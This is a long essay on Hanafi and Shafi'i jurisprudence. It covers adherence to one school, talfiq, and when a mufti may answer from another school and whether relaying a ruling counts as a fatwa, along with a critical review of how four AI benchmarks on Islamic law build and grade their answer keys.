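SeekersGuidance's *Is Following One Madhhab Obligatory?* cites Ibn Abidin for the opposite answer, that the layman has no school and that even someone who has committed himself to one need not stay in it. If his prayer breaks his own school's rules but meets another's, a jurist may declare it valid. Ibn Abidin also reproduces Ibn al-Humam's advice that a person who gets conflicting answers from two mujtahids does better to take the answer his heart inclines to. He may still take the other, because his inclination proves nothing and his only duty is to follow a mujtahid.

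Rahman and SeekersGuidance each present their answer as the Hanafi position. Rahman relies on early jurists of the school and dismisses Ibn al-Humam as a later dissenter, while SeekersGuidance relies on Ibn Abidin's judgment of which opinion is soundest. So a Hanafi can't find out whether she may follow a Shafi'i ruling just by asking what her school holds. Shafi'i jurists disagree as well. Al-Nawawi reports that most of them said the layman has no school, but Darul Tahqiq's *Do I Need To Follow a Madhab?* quotes Ibn Hajar al-Haytami rejecting that claim.

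Taqi Usmani offers a more moderate defence of the duty. In his contribution to Usmani and colleagues, he says that keeping to one school is a fatwa that jurists issued to stop people from following their desires, not a ruling of Islamic law in itself. If so, the duty rests partly on a prediction about how people behave, and there is some evidence for it. Ibrahim, in *Pragmatism in Islamic Law*, examined over a thousand Egyptian court cases from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and found that people of low social standing used the differences between schools to avoid stricter rules. Court records can't show whether this harmed their religion.

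### Two true reports and an invalid prayer

Many jurists who let lay people move between schools still forbid talfiq, which means combining rulings from different schools in one matter so that the result is valid in none of them. The usual example concerns the ritual washing before prayer. Under Shafi'i doctrine, a man has to wash again after touching his wife's skin but not after bleeding, while under Hanafi doctrine he has to wash again after bleeding but not after touching her.

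Suppose a man washes for prayer, touches his wife and then has a nosebleed. He reads that touching her doesn't undo the washing in the Hanafi school and that bleeding doesn't undo it in the Shafi'i school. Both reports are true. But if he prays without washing again, his prayer is invalid in the Hanafi school because he bled, and in the Shafi'i school because he touched her. His mistake was to combine the two rulings without regard to which school each came from.

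A single true report can have the same effect. Usmani's *Issuing a Fatwa on the Ruling of Another Madhhab* quotes the thirteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Qarafi on a question he received from a Shafi'i. The man's socks were stitched with pig's hair, water from his washing had touched it, and he wanted to know whether he could pray. The Maliki school counts the hair as pure, but al-Qarafi knew that Shafi'is wipe only part of the head when they wash, whereas Malik required wiping all of it. He told the man that his prayer would be invalid according to Malik because he had wiped only part of his head, and according to al-Shafi'i because of the pig's hair. If al-Qarafi had said only that the Maliki school counts pig's hair as pure, the report would have been accurate, but the man would probably have relied on it and prayed.

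Jurists disagree about how far the ban on talfiq extends. Ashraf Ali Thanawi applied it only within a single act. He let a man wash by Shafi'i rules and then pray by Hanafi ones, even if neither school would accept the prayer, because washing and praying are two acts. Al-Qarafi was stricter and would not let a Maliki take a full ritual bath without the rubbing that Malik requires, because Malikis also leave out a formula that al-Shafi'i requires in prayer. Thanawi's test would seem to permit this. The sixteenth-century Hanafi jurist Ibn Nujaym allowed talfiq and denied that the ban was the Hanafi school's position, though Usmani finds that most later jurists of all four schools upheld it.

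Collecting the easiest rulings (tatabbu' al-rukhas) is a separate fault. Each act may be valid in some school, but jurists object to the motive. Usmani and colleagues quote an example from Ibn Taymiyya about a neighbour's right to take over the purchase when someone sells the property next door. Jurists disagree about whether the right exists, but Ibn Taymiyya says they all forbid a man to assert it when he is the neighbour but deny it when he is the buyer. According to Rahman, Ibn al-Humam allowed people to seek out the easiest rulings, contrary to an earlier consensus.

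### When a mufti may answer from another school

A mufti normally answers from his own school. Usmani allows three exceptions. A mufti may depart from his school when there is a pressing need, or when a judge has already decided a case under another school's rule. He may also do so if he has deep knowledge of the evidence and finds an authentic and clear hadith with nothing against it except the opinion of his school's founder.

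A mufti may give another school's ruling in a case of need, but the hardship must be severe and real, and he should confirm this with other scholars and experts in the relevant field. He should check the ruling with the other school's scholars, because he may misread its technical terms. The ruling must not be an isolated one that the great majority of jurists condemned. He must also adopt it with all its conditions, to avoid leading the questioner into talfiq. Hanafi muftis have used this exception to give the Maliki ruling to wives of missing men.

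The mufti should also say which school he is answering from. Ibn Abidin reasoned that people come to a Hanafi mufti to learn what the Hanafi authorities held, not what he personally thinks. The Shafi'i jurist al-Qaffal sometimes asked a questioner whether he wanted al-Qaffal's own opinion or al-Shafi'i's. He said he might report the Shafi'i ruling even if his own reasoning led him to agree with Abu Hanifa.

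### Whether the question of right has moved to the choice

Al-Qaffal left the questioner to decide whose opinion to act on. This suggests that naming a school only changes the question of right and wrong from whether the marriage is valid to why anyone should follow the Hanafi school on it.

A school can't prove its own authority to someone who doesn't already accept it. The Hanafi jurist Qadi Khan told muftis to follow the school's founding authorities where they agreed, since the truth was evidently with them. Usmani quotes another Hanafi, Ibn Qadi Samawah, who replied that this merely reflected Qadi Khan's good opinion of them. He added that nobody had shown they were more careful than Malik or al-Shafi'i, and that scholars compiled the six main hadith collections only after their time. Hart similarly argued that the rule of recognition supplies the test for other rules' validity but can't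 itself pass or fail it. An outsider therefore needs some other reason to choose the Hanafi school, such as evidence that Abu Hanifa was the most learned of the schools' founders.

But many people who ask what a school holds are not choosing one. A woman who has followed the Hanafi school all her life may ask what it holds about her marriage. Her adherence is a fact about her, like the vegetarianism of Raz's friend, and a mufti can answer her without defending the school. A historian who asks about Hanafi doctrine isn't choosing a school to live by either.

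This reply shows that an answerer can often avoid the question of right, but the questioner may still face it. A lifelong Hanafi can wonder whether she must follow the Hanafi ruling this time, and Rahman and SeekersGuidance would give her different advice. The answerer also faces the question if he chooses her school by default. Listing the rulings of all four schools would reduce the problem but still leave out others, such as followers of Imami Shi'i law. Ekrem Buğra Ekinci records that the Ottomans refused a request from Nadir Shah of Iran to recognise it as a fifth school.

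### Rival movements within the Hanafi school

Someone who has chosen the Hanafi school may still have to choose between movements that claim to represent it. The Deobandis are named after a seminary that opened in the Indian town of Deoband in 1866, and the Barelvis after Bareilly, the home town of Ahmad Rida, who gave the strict advice about the afternoon prayer. Both movements are Hanafi, study Ibn Abidin and agree on most points of law. But they disagree about devotional practices such as celebrating the Prophet's birthday, and in the early twentieth century Ahmad Rida declared several leading Deobandis, including Thanawi, to be unbelievers. A reporter who asks one movement's muftis for "the Hanafi position" on the celebration has taken a side, perhaps without noticing.

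Rulers have also influenced who counts as an authority. In *The Second Formation of Islamic Law*, Burak (2013) argues that the Ottoman dynasty adopted one branch of the Hanafi school and helped shape its doctrine. Sixteenth-century jurists in the state's service wrote genealogies that traced their learning back to Abu Hanifa. They left out most of the Hanafi jurists who had worked in the Arab provinces since the later fifteenth century, except those whose books the state had adopted. So the genealogies, like Ibn Kamal's ranking, are not a neutral guide to whose preferences count.

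Rahman says that the duty to keep to one school is the prevalent position among Deobandis and in the Indian subcontinent, then argues that it is also the stronger Hanafi position. Readers can accept the first claim and dispute the second. A reporter can likewise say what Deobandi muftis and Barelvi muftis each hold about the birthday celebration.

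## How AI answers are graded against a school's position

Most AI tests mark responses against an answer key, so somebody has to decide what the Shafi'i school holds before a test can include "What does the Shafi'i school hold?" That decision determines which AI systems get the question right. A reporter has more freedom. If someone asks him about celebrating the Prophet's birthday, he can answer that Deobandi and Barelvi muftis disagree.

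At least four tests grade AI answers on Islamic law against a school's position. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, which asks for written answers on worship, marriage and divorce. Abdelaal and colleagues built IslamicMMLU, a multiple-choice test. Elmahjub and colleagues built IslamicLegalBench, which concentrates on contracts, property and family law, and covers the Zahiri school and two Shi'i schools as well as the four large Sunni ones. The newest test, IslamicTurathBench, covers seven fields of classical Islamic scholarship, including law. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) present it in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*.

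| Test | Questions | Source of the answers | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA (Atif and colleagues) | 120, each for four schools in two languages | An encyclopedia of Islamic law from Kuwait | GPT-4o: 46% fully correct in English, 28% in Arabic |
| IslamicMMLU, law section (Abdelaal and colleagues) | 3,200 with one right answer, 800 with no school named | Al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four schools | Gemini 3 Flash: 89.1% of the 3,200 |
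| IslamicLegalBench (Elmahjub and colleagues) | 718 | 38 books from seven schools | GPT-5: 67.65% |
| IslamicTurathBench (Gaben and colleagues) | 3,465, about a seventh of them on law | 35 books | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.889 out of 1 |

We can't compare these scores directly because a system that guesses will get about 25% on IslamicMMLU, where every question has four options, but almost nothing on FiqhQA. Companies have since replaced GPT-4o and most of the other systems, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The answer keys remain useful for longer because designers can use them to grade later systems.

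### Where the answers come from

Atif and colleagues chose rulings, which are a school's established positions, rather than fatwas, which a mufti fits to the questioner's circumstances. This makes sense for a test, since nobody can mark a fatwa without knowing those circumstances. They extracted the rulings by hand from the Kuwaiti encyclopedia, which sets out the four schools' positions by topic. OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned each ruling into a question with answers and translated the result into English, and human reviewers corrected its work.

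One of their questions is about performing the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, as the Prophet did for the ruler of Abyssinia. According to the encyclopedia, "Abu Hanifa, Malik, and their followers" held that Muslims in general should not do this. The answer key substitutes the founder's opinion for the school's position, since its Hanafi answer is only that Abu Hanifa held this view and regarded the Abyssinian case as a special privilege of the Prophet.

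This does no harm here, because the encyclopedia reports that Abu Hanifa's followers agreed with him. But it would make the answer key wrong wherever later jurists preferred another opinion. On the usual account of sharecropping, a designer who recorded Abu Hanifa's view would enter "void", and a system that correctly answered "valid", the relied-upon position, would lose the mark. For marriage to an unsuitable husband, the designer could not choose an entry by looking for Abu Hanifa's view, since both competing rulings go back to him.

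Abdelaal and colleagues took all their law questions from one work, *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, which al-Jaziri wrote for Al-Azhar University in Cairo. Three OpenAI models each extracted rulings from the book's 2,221 pages, and a program kept the majority version. A fourth model compared the results with al-Jaziri's text. It passed 85%, sent 12% back for correction and rejected 3%. The process produced 2,163 rulings on 797 topics, and GPT-5.1 wrote questions from them.

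Such checks can show that the key matches al-Jaziri, but not that al-Jaziri gives the position each school relies on. If he gives one opinion where a school's authorities held two, the key will contain only that one. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that using a single source limits how well the test covers minority opinions within a school.

For IslamicLegalBench, an associate professor of law read all of the benchmark's 38 books and wrote 271 questions with answers, which the team expanded to 718. The system receives a book's title, author, school and period, and a page number. It may, for example, have to list Abu Hanifa's conditions for a sale with advance payment from the cited page. In the largest group (267 questions), the system only has to say whether a named book discusses a given subject, such as a buyer's right to return defective goods. Most of these questions can be answered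 without deciding which opinion counts as the school's.

IslamicTurathBench draws on six law books, all by Shafi'i authors, and Gaben and colleagues don't claim to cover every school. A researcher chose passages from the books, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions about them, and rewrote the drafts she kept. Three professors then reviewed the questions. One question is whether a woman may act as an agent in the divorce of her husband's other wife, "according to the stronger view in the Shafi'i school". The phrase indicates that Shafi'i jurists have held more than one view and specifies which one the system should report. Another question is when a fasting person must break the fast, and it names no school. That is fair only if the schools agree on the answer or the answer key allows for their differences. Otherwise, a correct Hanafi answer could be marked wrong because the designers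 took their key from a Shafi'i book.

### Checking the key and the grading

For FiqhQA, two people graded a sample of the AI systems' English answers and two graded a sample of the Arabic ones. Atif and colleagues report agreement between graders of 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures measure how consistently the graders compared answers with the answer key. They would be just as high if the key were wrong, as long as both graders followed it.

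Atif and colleagues say that they know the Hanafi school best and that they found and corrected several mistakes in its entries. The Hanafi part of the answer key is therefore probably more reliable than the rest. This may help explain why GPT-4o's English answers were fully correct on 56% of the Hanafi questions but only 37% of the Maliki ones, since a system loses marks when it gives a correct Maliki answer and the key contains a wrong one. Atif and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the internet contains more Hanafi material, which may also be true.

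Abdelaal and colleagues had a professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar review 213 of the 4,000 law questions with their answers. He approved 207, asked for small changes to three and rejected three, two of them because they attributed a ruling to the wrong school. If the sample is representative, about 1% of the questions, or nearly 40, have this fault. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be as high as 3%. That is a good result for an answer key that AI models largely produced. But Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 1.2 percentage points on the law questions, and errors on this scale could affect a difference that small. With only one reviewer, it is also unclear whether another jurist would have approved the same 207.

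Gaben and colleagues checked their answer key most thoroughly. They used a trial run to find 462 suspect questions, for example those on which GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored badly or two AI graders disagreed sharply. Experts reviewed all 462 and corrected 112, or 3.2% of the test. In 12 multiple-choice questions, the key had marked the wrong option as correct.

However, the audit can miss some errors in the answer key. If GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both make a mistake that is also in the key, they get full marks and nobody has a reason to recheck the question. The audit is therefore better at finding errors that lowered these systems' scores than errors that raised them, and these two systems finished first and second. The effect is probably small, but reviewing randomly chosen questions would have avoided it.

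Three professors of Islamic studies also answered 148 of the questions and were not allowed to consult books. They averaged 0.754, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.900 on the same questions. This doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro would make a better mufti, because the professors had to answer outside their own specialities and a mufti would normally look up a ruling. Most of the gap came from questions that supplied a passage. On questions with neither a passage nor a list of options, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.771 and the professors scored 0.748.

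Written answers also need a grader who can tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In FiqhQA, GPT-4o did most of this grading, although it had drafted the answer key and was one of the systems under test. Its agreement with the human graders was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, not much lower than the human graders' agreement with each other. But its grading instructions did not cover differences in legal terms between schools. For example, Hanafis use *wajib* for a distinct grade of obligation, while other schools treat it as equivalent to *fard*. Without this distinction, a grader could accept a wrong Hanafi answer or reject a right one.

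A system may also have good reason not to give a ruling. Atif and colleagues told systems in some experiments to reply "I don't know" if they had any doubt, and counted only that reply as abstaining. A system that replies "The Hanafi books do not settle this" is making a claim about the school rather than about its own knowledge, and a grader with a one-answer key would probably mark that claim wrong even if it were true.

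### What 67.65% means

GPT-5's 67.65% on IslamicLegalBench is the average of its scores on 13 types of question, which Elmahjub and colleagues weighted equally. Their results for each type imply that GPT-5 answered 553 of the 718 questions correctly, or 77%. The five questions that compare the views of different authorities count for as much as the 267 about what a book discusses. One more correct answer among those five would have raised GPT-5's score by about 1.5 percentage points.

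Equal weighting is defensible because the easiest and largest group would otherwise dominate, but the separate results are more informative than either average. GPT-5 was right 94% of the time about whether a book discusses a subject, but only 47% of the time when listing the conditions of a ruling. Those conditions often matter most to the person asking. For example, a woman who learns that the Hanafi school lets her marry without a guardian, but not that the husband must be a suitable match, could end up in a marriage that the school considers void.

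Elmahjub and colleagues also included 51 questions based on false assumptions. One states that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if there are only three. Another describes *Bada'i' al-sana'i'*, a Hanafi work, as a major Maliki one. GPT-5 accepted the false assumption in nine of the 51 questions, and GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, did so in 44. A user who names the wrong school may therefore get an answer that is wrongly presented as that school's position.

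### A question about congregational prayer

In the IslamicMMLU question about the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer, the correct option is "communal obligation". This means the community sins if nobody holds the prayer, but individuals may stay away if enough others attend. "Recommended", the Maliki ruling, counts as wrong.

Shafi'i jurists commonly treat al-Rafi'i (d. 1226) and al-Nawawi (d. 1277) as the two main authorities on their school's relied-upon positions. By the usual account, they disagreed on this question, with al-Rafi'i holding that congregational prayer is strongly recommended and al-Nawawi that it is a communal obligation. Later Shafi'is generally follow al-Nawawi when the two differ. If this account is right, the answer key gives the school's relied-upon position, but al-Rafi'i would have chosen a different option.

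A system that chooses "recommended" gets no marks. It may have confused the Shafi'i school with the Maliki one, which Abdelaal and colleagues list as a common error, or it may have picked up al-Rafi'i's opinion from a Shafi'i book. The score doesn't show which happened, because the answer is "recommended" in both cases. Even a better-informed system couldn't explain that most Shafi'is follow al-Nawawi but that al-Rafi'i disagreed, because the instructions ask for a single letter.

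Marking "recommended" wrong is fair if "the Shafi'i position" means the relied-upon position, but unfair if it means an opinion that a leading Shafi'i authority held. The question doesn't specify which. Most readers would probably assume the first, and adding "relied-upon" to the question would remove the doubt.

This would not be enough for every question. Al-Haskafi and Ibn Abidin disagreed about which opinion on the afternoon prayer Hanafi muftis should follow in their fatwas. A designer testing for the relied-upon Hanafi position would have to side with one of them, most likely Ibn Abidin, before writing the answer key.

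### Questions that name no school

In the 800 IslamicMMLU questions that name no school, each option is a different school's ruling, so a system with no preference would choose each school's rulings about 200 times.

Abdelaal and colleagues measure departures from this with the chi-squared statistic. For each school, they square the difference between the actual number of choices and 200, divide by 200, and then add the four results. Because some of the 26 systems they tested could have looked biased by chance, they set a strict threshold for significance, equivalent to a chi-squared value of about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a value of 16.06, exceeded it.

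This conflicts with their report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. That is 285 of the 800 questions, or 85 more than expected, so the Hanbali choices alone contribute 85²/200, or about 36. Even if GPT-5.1 divided the remaining 515 choices as evenly as possible among the other three schools, they would add about 12, for a total of at least 48. The same problem affects several systems built for Arabic, which reportedly chose the Hanafi ruling 32–33% of the time. A share of 32% implies a value of at least 21.

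So either some of the percentages are wrong or more systems than Claude Opus 4.5 have a significant preference. The significance claim could be correct if the calculation for GPT-5.1 used fewer than about 250 answers instead of 800. It would be unwise to cite this test as evidence that most systems are balanced until someone recalculates the statistics from the original counts. Abdelaal and colleagues' explanation for the Arabic systems is also doubtful. They suggest that the systems' training data came from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates, but Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali.

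Some of the questions also measure preference poorly. One is about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. In the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. The other three options all make it invalid or void, in slightly different words. A system that leans towards "invalid" has to choose among those three, and its choice may depend more on the wording than on any preference for the Maliki, Shafi'i or Hanbali school.

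An even split between schools isn't clearly the best result either, since any default needs a justification. Gemini 3 Flash came very close to an even split, with a chi-squared value of 0.32. But a user who asks such a system several questions could get a Hanafi ruling on one and a Shafi'i ruling on the next. If he touched his wife and then bled, and asked whether each undid his washing for prayer, he might combine the answers and pray in a way that neither school accepts. A system that always followed one school would look heavily biased on this test but would avoid that problem. Asking the user which school he follows would be better still, but a system can't do that when it has to choose a lettered answer.

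### Fairer answer keys

The simplest remedy is to name the book in the question, as Elmahjub and colleagues do. A designer could ask what al-Nawawi held about congregational prayer in a particular work, and al-Rafi'i's opinion would no longer be a possible answer. Anyone with the book could check the answer key. But the test would measure knowledge of al-Nawawi rather than of the Shafi'i school. A system might accurately report what both jurists wrote and still fail to report that later Shafi'is generally prefer al-Nawawi, which someone asking for the school's position most needs to learn.

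Another remedy is to accept several answers. Gaben and colleagues do this for 32 of their written questions. For each one, the key lists the acceptable answers and states how many a complete response must include. If the key for the congregational prayer question required only one, "recommended" and "communal obligation" would both get full marks. No system would lose marks for following al-Rafi'i, but the test would not show whether a system could identify the opinion the school relies on. If the key required both answers, a system would have to report the disagreement, and a brief reply giving just the relied-upon position would be incomplete, even though the question asked only for the school's position.

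A designer can also give credit for reporting disagreement accurately. In FiqhQA's abstention experiments, systems were told to mention any disagreement within the school. But the grader compared each response with a single reference answer and gave the top score only if the two had identical meanings, so a system could lose marks for following the instructions. Atif and colleagues recognise that extra relevant information may reduce a score to "partially correct", and that such answers arguably deserve full marks. GPT-4o's Arabic answers were partially correct 53% of the time, so the effect could be large, though it is unclear from the published scores how many of them lost marks for this reason.

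To grade such answers, the key would have to record each opinion, who held it and which one the school relies on. On congregational prayer, a system could get full marks for "communal obligation", whether or not it mentioned al-Rafi'i, and partial marks for "recommended" if it attributed that opinion to him. It should lose marks for inventing a disagreement, because otherwise it could safely answer "scholars differ" to every question. Writing such a key would take a specialist much longer than choosing one option out of four, so a designer with 820 questions might reasonably do it only for those on which a school's authorities are known to disagree.

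This seems the best of these remedies for testing whether a system can report a school's position, because it rewards what a careful human reporter would do. It also works where the ranking is disputed. For the Hanafi afternoon prayer, a system could get full marks for reporting both shadow lengths and correctly identifying who prefers each.

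## Whether transmitting a ruling to a lay follower is a fatwa

A test designer marking an answer about the afternoon prayer only has to know whether it is accurate, but a worshipper may pray by the answer a mufti gives him, so Muslim jurists also had to decide who may give one and who is to blame if it is wrong. At first they required every mufti to be a mujtahid, who reached his fatwa by his own reasoning from the sources. But mujtahids became scarce, and most people who answered questions were themselves followers who took their rulings from Abu Hanifa or al-Shafi'i. When such a follower tells a bride what the Hanafi school holds about her marriage, it isn't obvious whether he is giving her a fatwa or only reporting someone else's.

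### Muftis who are not mujtahids

Ibn al-Humam, a fifteenth-century Hanafi whose own rank jurists dispute, wrote that legal theorists had settled that only a mujtahid is a mufti. Ibn Abidin quotes him in *Radd al-muhtar*, in a passage Brooks translates. Someone who has merely memorised a mujtahid's opinions is not a mufti, and when asked a question he must report the opinion of a mujtahid such as Abu Hanifa. Ibn al-Humam concluded that the "fatwas" of his own day were not really fatwas but reports of a real mufti's words. Such reports are descriptive in form, but he took it for granted that questioners would act on them.

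This strict definition lets the people it excludes keep answering questions. Abu Hanifa reportedly said that nobody may give a fatwa on his school's opinions without knowing the basis for them. If he meant everyone who answers questions, most later Hanafis would have had to stop. ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn explain that he was speaking to mujtahids, who alone are muftis in the strict sense, so someone who only passes on Abu Hanifa's fatwa need not have mastered the arguments for it.

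Shafi'i jurists had been arguing about this for centuries. Al-Halimi, a leading Shafi'i in Central Asia, held that no one may give a fatwa on a question where he follows another jurist. Al-Qaffal allowed it to anybody who had memorised a founder's doctrine, even if he missed its finer points, while al-Qaffal's student Abu Muhammad al-Juwayni insisted on complete mastery. In the thirteenth century, Ibn al-Salah tried to reconcile the two sides, and al-Nawawi gives Ibn al-Salah's solution in a chapter translated as *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*. Ibn al-Salah took al-Halimi and those who agreed with him to mean only that a follower must not present a ruling as his own and should say "The school of al-Shafi'i is such-and-such." People who do this are not really muftis, but jurists count them as muftis because they stand in for muftis and do their work.

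This may be too kind to al-Halimi, whose rule seems to be about who may answer rather than how to word the answer. But it brings Ibn al-Salah close to Ibn al-Humam. They agree about what the follower is doing and differ mainly over whether to call him a mufti.

Ibn Daqiq al-'Id, a jurist who died in Egypt in 1302, defended the practice as necessary. He thought that if only mujtahids could answer, people would either suffer great hardship or do as they pleased. He considered it enough for a trustworthy person who understood the founder's opinion to pass it on, because the questioner would then be convinced that he had heard God's command. He cited a precedent from the Prophet's lifetime, when Ali sent al-Miqdad to ask about ritual purity on his behalf.

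Al-Miqdad carried a message, and nobody would call him a mufti for that. But his task was easier than a modern Hanafi's, because he had one living authority to ask and one answer to carry back. Someone who relays Hanafi doctrine has to make sure that an opinion is the school's. Ibn al-Humam accepted as evidence either a chain of transmitters going back to the mujtahid or a famous book such as one of al-Shaybani's.

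Later books are less reliable. Earlier Hanafi jurists had allowed payment for teaching the Qur'an, because they feared that people would otherwise stop learning it. ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn give the example of Abu Bakr al-Haddad, a fourteenth-century Hanafi who mistakenly wrote that the school allows payment for reciting it. Many later authors copied him, and some extended the permission to any act of worship. Ibn ‘Abidīn knew of mistakes that had spread in this way through some twenty books. So someone who faithfully repeats what several manuals agree on may still misreport the school.

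Passing on a ruling also raises the question of whom the lay follower is following. According to al-Nawawi, a man who knows only a book or two of Shafi'i law may, if no mufti is within reach, pass on a ruling from a trustworthy book that covers the exact question, and whoever acts on it is following the founder of the school. That seems right, since the man has added nothing. But Imam al-Haramayn, Abu Muhammad al-Juwayni's son, held that the follower is also following the founder when a qualified jurist has derived a new ruling by the founder's methods. Ibn al-Salah connected this with a dispute about whether such a ruling may be attributed to al-Shafi'i, and the better view was that it may not. If the ruling isn't al-Shafi'i's, it is hard to see how someone who acts on it is following only him. Similarly, a Hanafi who returned two books because of the Karachi fatwa on cryptocurrency would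 seem to be following Taqi Usmani at least as much as Abu Hanifa.

### Fatwas and court judgments

Even a mujtahid's fatwa is a kind of report. Ibn al-Salah compared the mufti to a narrator of hadith, because the mufti informs people about God's law. This is why a mufti may answer a question from a close relative, although a witness may not testify for one.

Al-Qarafi, the Maliki who answered the question about pig's hair, wrote a book on the difference between fatwas and judgments. By the usual account, he compared God to a chief judge, a mufti to the chief judge's interpreter, and a judge to the chief judge's deputy. The interpreter passes on what the chief judge has said and adds nothing, while the deputy makes binding decisions on the chief judge's authority.

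Calling an answer a report therefore doesn't show that it isn't a fatwa. A mujtahid and a transmitter both report, but the mujtahid reports what God's law is, as far as he can tell, while the transmitter reports what Abu Hanifa or the Hanafi school held. The transmitter can be right about this even if Abu Hanifa was mistaken about God's law.

‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn list four differences between a fatwa and a judgment. A fatwa does not bind the questioner the way a judgment binds the parties. A judge has to establish the facts, while a mufti can accept the questioner's account, which is why muftis often begin with "the ruling for the situation mentioned in the query is". A mufti may tell someone that an act is recommended or disliked, whereas a judge orders people to do something or stop doing it. Muftis also answer questions about belief, which judges seldom have to decide.

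The first two differences matter most for the bride. When the Lahore High Court upheld Saima Waheed's marriage, its judgment bound her father, who had contested it. If a Hanafi mufti had told her the marriage was valid, his answer would have bound nobody, and he could have relied on her account of her husband without hearing her father.

### Three answers to a bride

A fatwa in the full sense has five features: the person giving it is qualified, it is given to a particular person, it applies the law to her circumstances, she may rely on it, and the person giving it is responsible if it is wrong.

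Al-Nawawi requires a mufti to be a trustworthy Muslim with sound judgment, and ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn add that he must have trained under an expert teacher and that other scholars must accept him. Someone who has only read books, however many, may not give fatwas.

The other features arise because the questioner has something to decide. In *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, al-Nawawi tells of two men who asked Ibn Abbas, the Prophet's cousin, whether a murderer can repent. Ibn Abbas told the first that there was no repentance and the second that there was. He explained that the first man looked as though he wanted to kill someone, whereas the second had already killed and came submissively, and he did not want to drive the second man to despair. As reports of doctrine, the two answers contradict each other. But al-Nawawi also quotes al-Saymari, an earlier Shafi'i, who approved of giving a severe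 answer to deter someone if the mufti can interpret the words in a sense he accepts.

Al-Nawawi also forbids a mufti to answer only that "there is a difference of opinion in this issue", because the questioner wants something to act on. The mufti should give the preferred opinion or, if he does not know it, wait until he does. An answer that only listed which Hanafi authorities favour one shadow length and which favour two could be an excellent report of the school's views, but it would be a poor fatwa because it would not tell the worshipper which length to follow.

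Suppose a bride who has married without a guardian reads in al-Marghinani's manual, "An adult woman may conclude her own marriage." He was qualified to give fatwas, but he was not answering her and knew nothing about her husband. ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn say that "fatwa" usually means an answer about a particular situation. They also use it in a wider sense for a jurist's answer to a general or hypothetical question, which would cover much of what law books contain. Al-Mawardi, one of al-Saymari's students, wanted muftis to leave out their proofs to keep fatwas different from books.

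She hears the second sentence, "The Hanafi school holds such a marriage valid", from a Hanafi mufti who is himself a follower. By Ibn al-Humam's definition, this is not a fatwa, because the mufti is relaying another's opinion. According to Ibn al-Salah, a follower ought to word a fatwa this way. So naming the school does not stop an answer from working as a fatwa, and in Ibn al-Salah's view it is what allows a follower to give one. Al-Nawawi recommends a more cautious wording, such as "I found it in a copy of the book of so-and-so", for a man who isn't sure of his text and isn't qualified to check it against the school's principles. Al-Nawawi says explicitly that this wording is not in the form of a fatwa.

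If an atheist historian told her the same thing, it would be equally true, but he would lack the qualifications. Al-Nawawi requires a questioner to find out whether the person she asks is qualified, so she would be at fault if she relied on the historian as she would on a mufti.

The second sentence also leaves her to judge whether hers is "such a marriage", one with a suitable husband and a proper dower. In the third sentence, "Your marriage is valid", the mufti has judged this for her. Ibn al-Salah lets him leave out the name of the school if everyone knows which one he answers from, so he may still be reporting Hanafi doctrine. If he did not follow the school himself, his words could be a detached statement. But he could not have learned from any book that this particular husband was suitable.

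Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century Maliki from Granada, explained why a mufti cannot take this part of the answer from anyone else. He distinguished two kinds of ijtihad, the independent reasoning that makes someone a mujtahid. One kind may die out before the world ends, but the other, deciding where an established ruling applies, will continue as long as people have duties. If a man leaves a third of his property to the poor, for example, some people are clearly poor and others are not, but somebody has to decide about those in between, and cannot follow an earlier jurist because none considered these people.

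‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn quote al-Shatibi with approval, although his point makes Ibn al-Humam's account harder to apply. A mufti who tells the bride that her marriage is valid relays the school's doctrine on adult women but uses his own judgment about her husband. In that respect he reasons as a mujtahid does, so this part of his answer is arguably a fatwa even in the strict sense. He can avoid judging the husband by giving a conditional answer, as al-Kawthari and Sedick did when they said a marriage was valid if the husband was a suitable match. Al-Nawawi recommends this wording for a mufti who wants to go beyond the facts he has been given in writing.

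The mufti is responsible for both of his sentences. ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn cite a hadith that the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge falls on whoever gave it. A mufti who misreports his school's position can also cause serious trouble in this life. Normally, if a mufti changes his mind on a disputed question, the questioner need not undo what she has already done. But Ibn al-Salah held that if a mufti who follows a school finds that his answer contradicts the founder's text, the questioner must undo what she did, because that text is to him what revelation is to a mujtahid. If a Shafi'i mufti told a couple that al-Shafi'i allowed marriage without a guardian, and then found that al-Shafi'i's text requires one, they would presumably have to separate.

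Jurists were less sure whether a mufti should pay for the damage. Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini held that a qualified mufti must pay if someone destroys property because of his clearly mistaken fatwa. An unqualified man owes nothing, because the questioner should have asked somebody else. Oddly, this treats the unqualified man more leniently than the qualified one. Al-Nawawi doubted the rule and suggested, as one alternative, that the mufti owes nothing, since a fatwa does not force anyone to act.

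### The follower's own premise

Someone might object that these distinctions make no difference to a woman who is already committed to the Hanafi school. She can reason as follows:

1. I follow the Hanafi school on marriage.
2. The Hanafi school holds that an adult woman's marriage without a guardian is valid if her husband is a suitable match and the dower is proper.
3. I am an adult, my husband is a suitable match and the dower is proper.
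4. So I may treat my marriage as valid.

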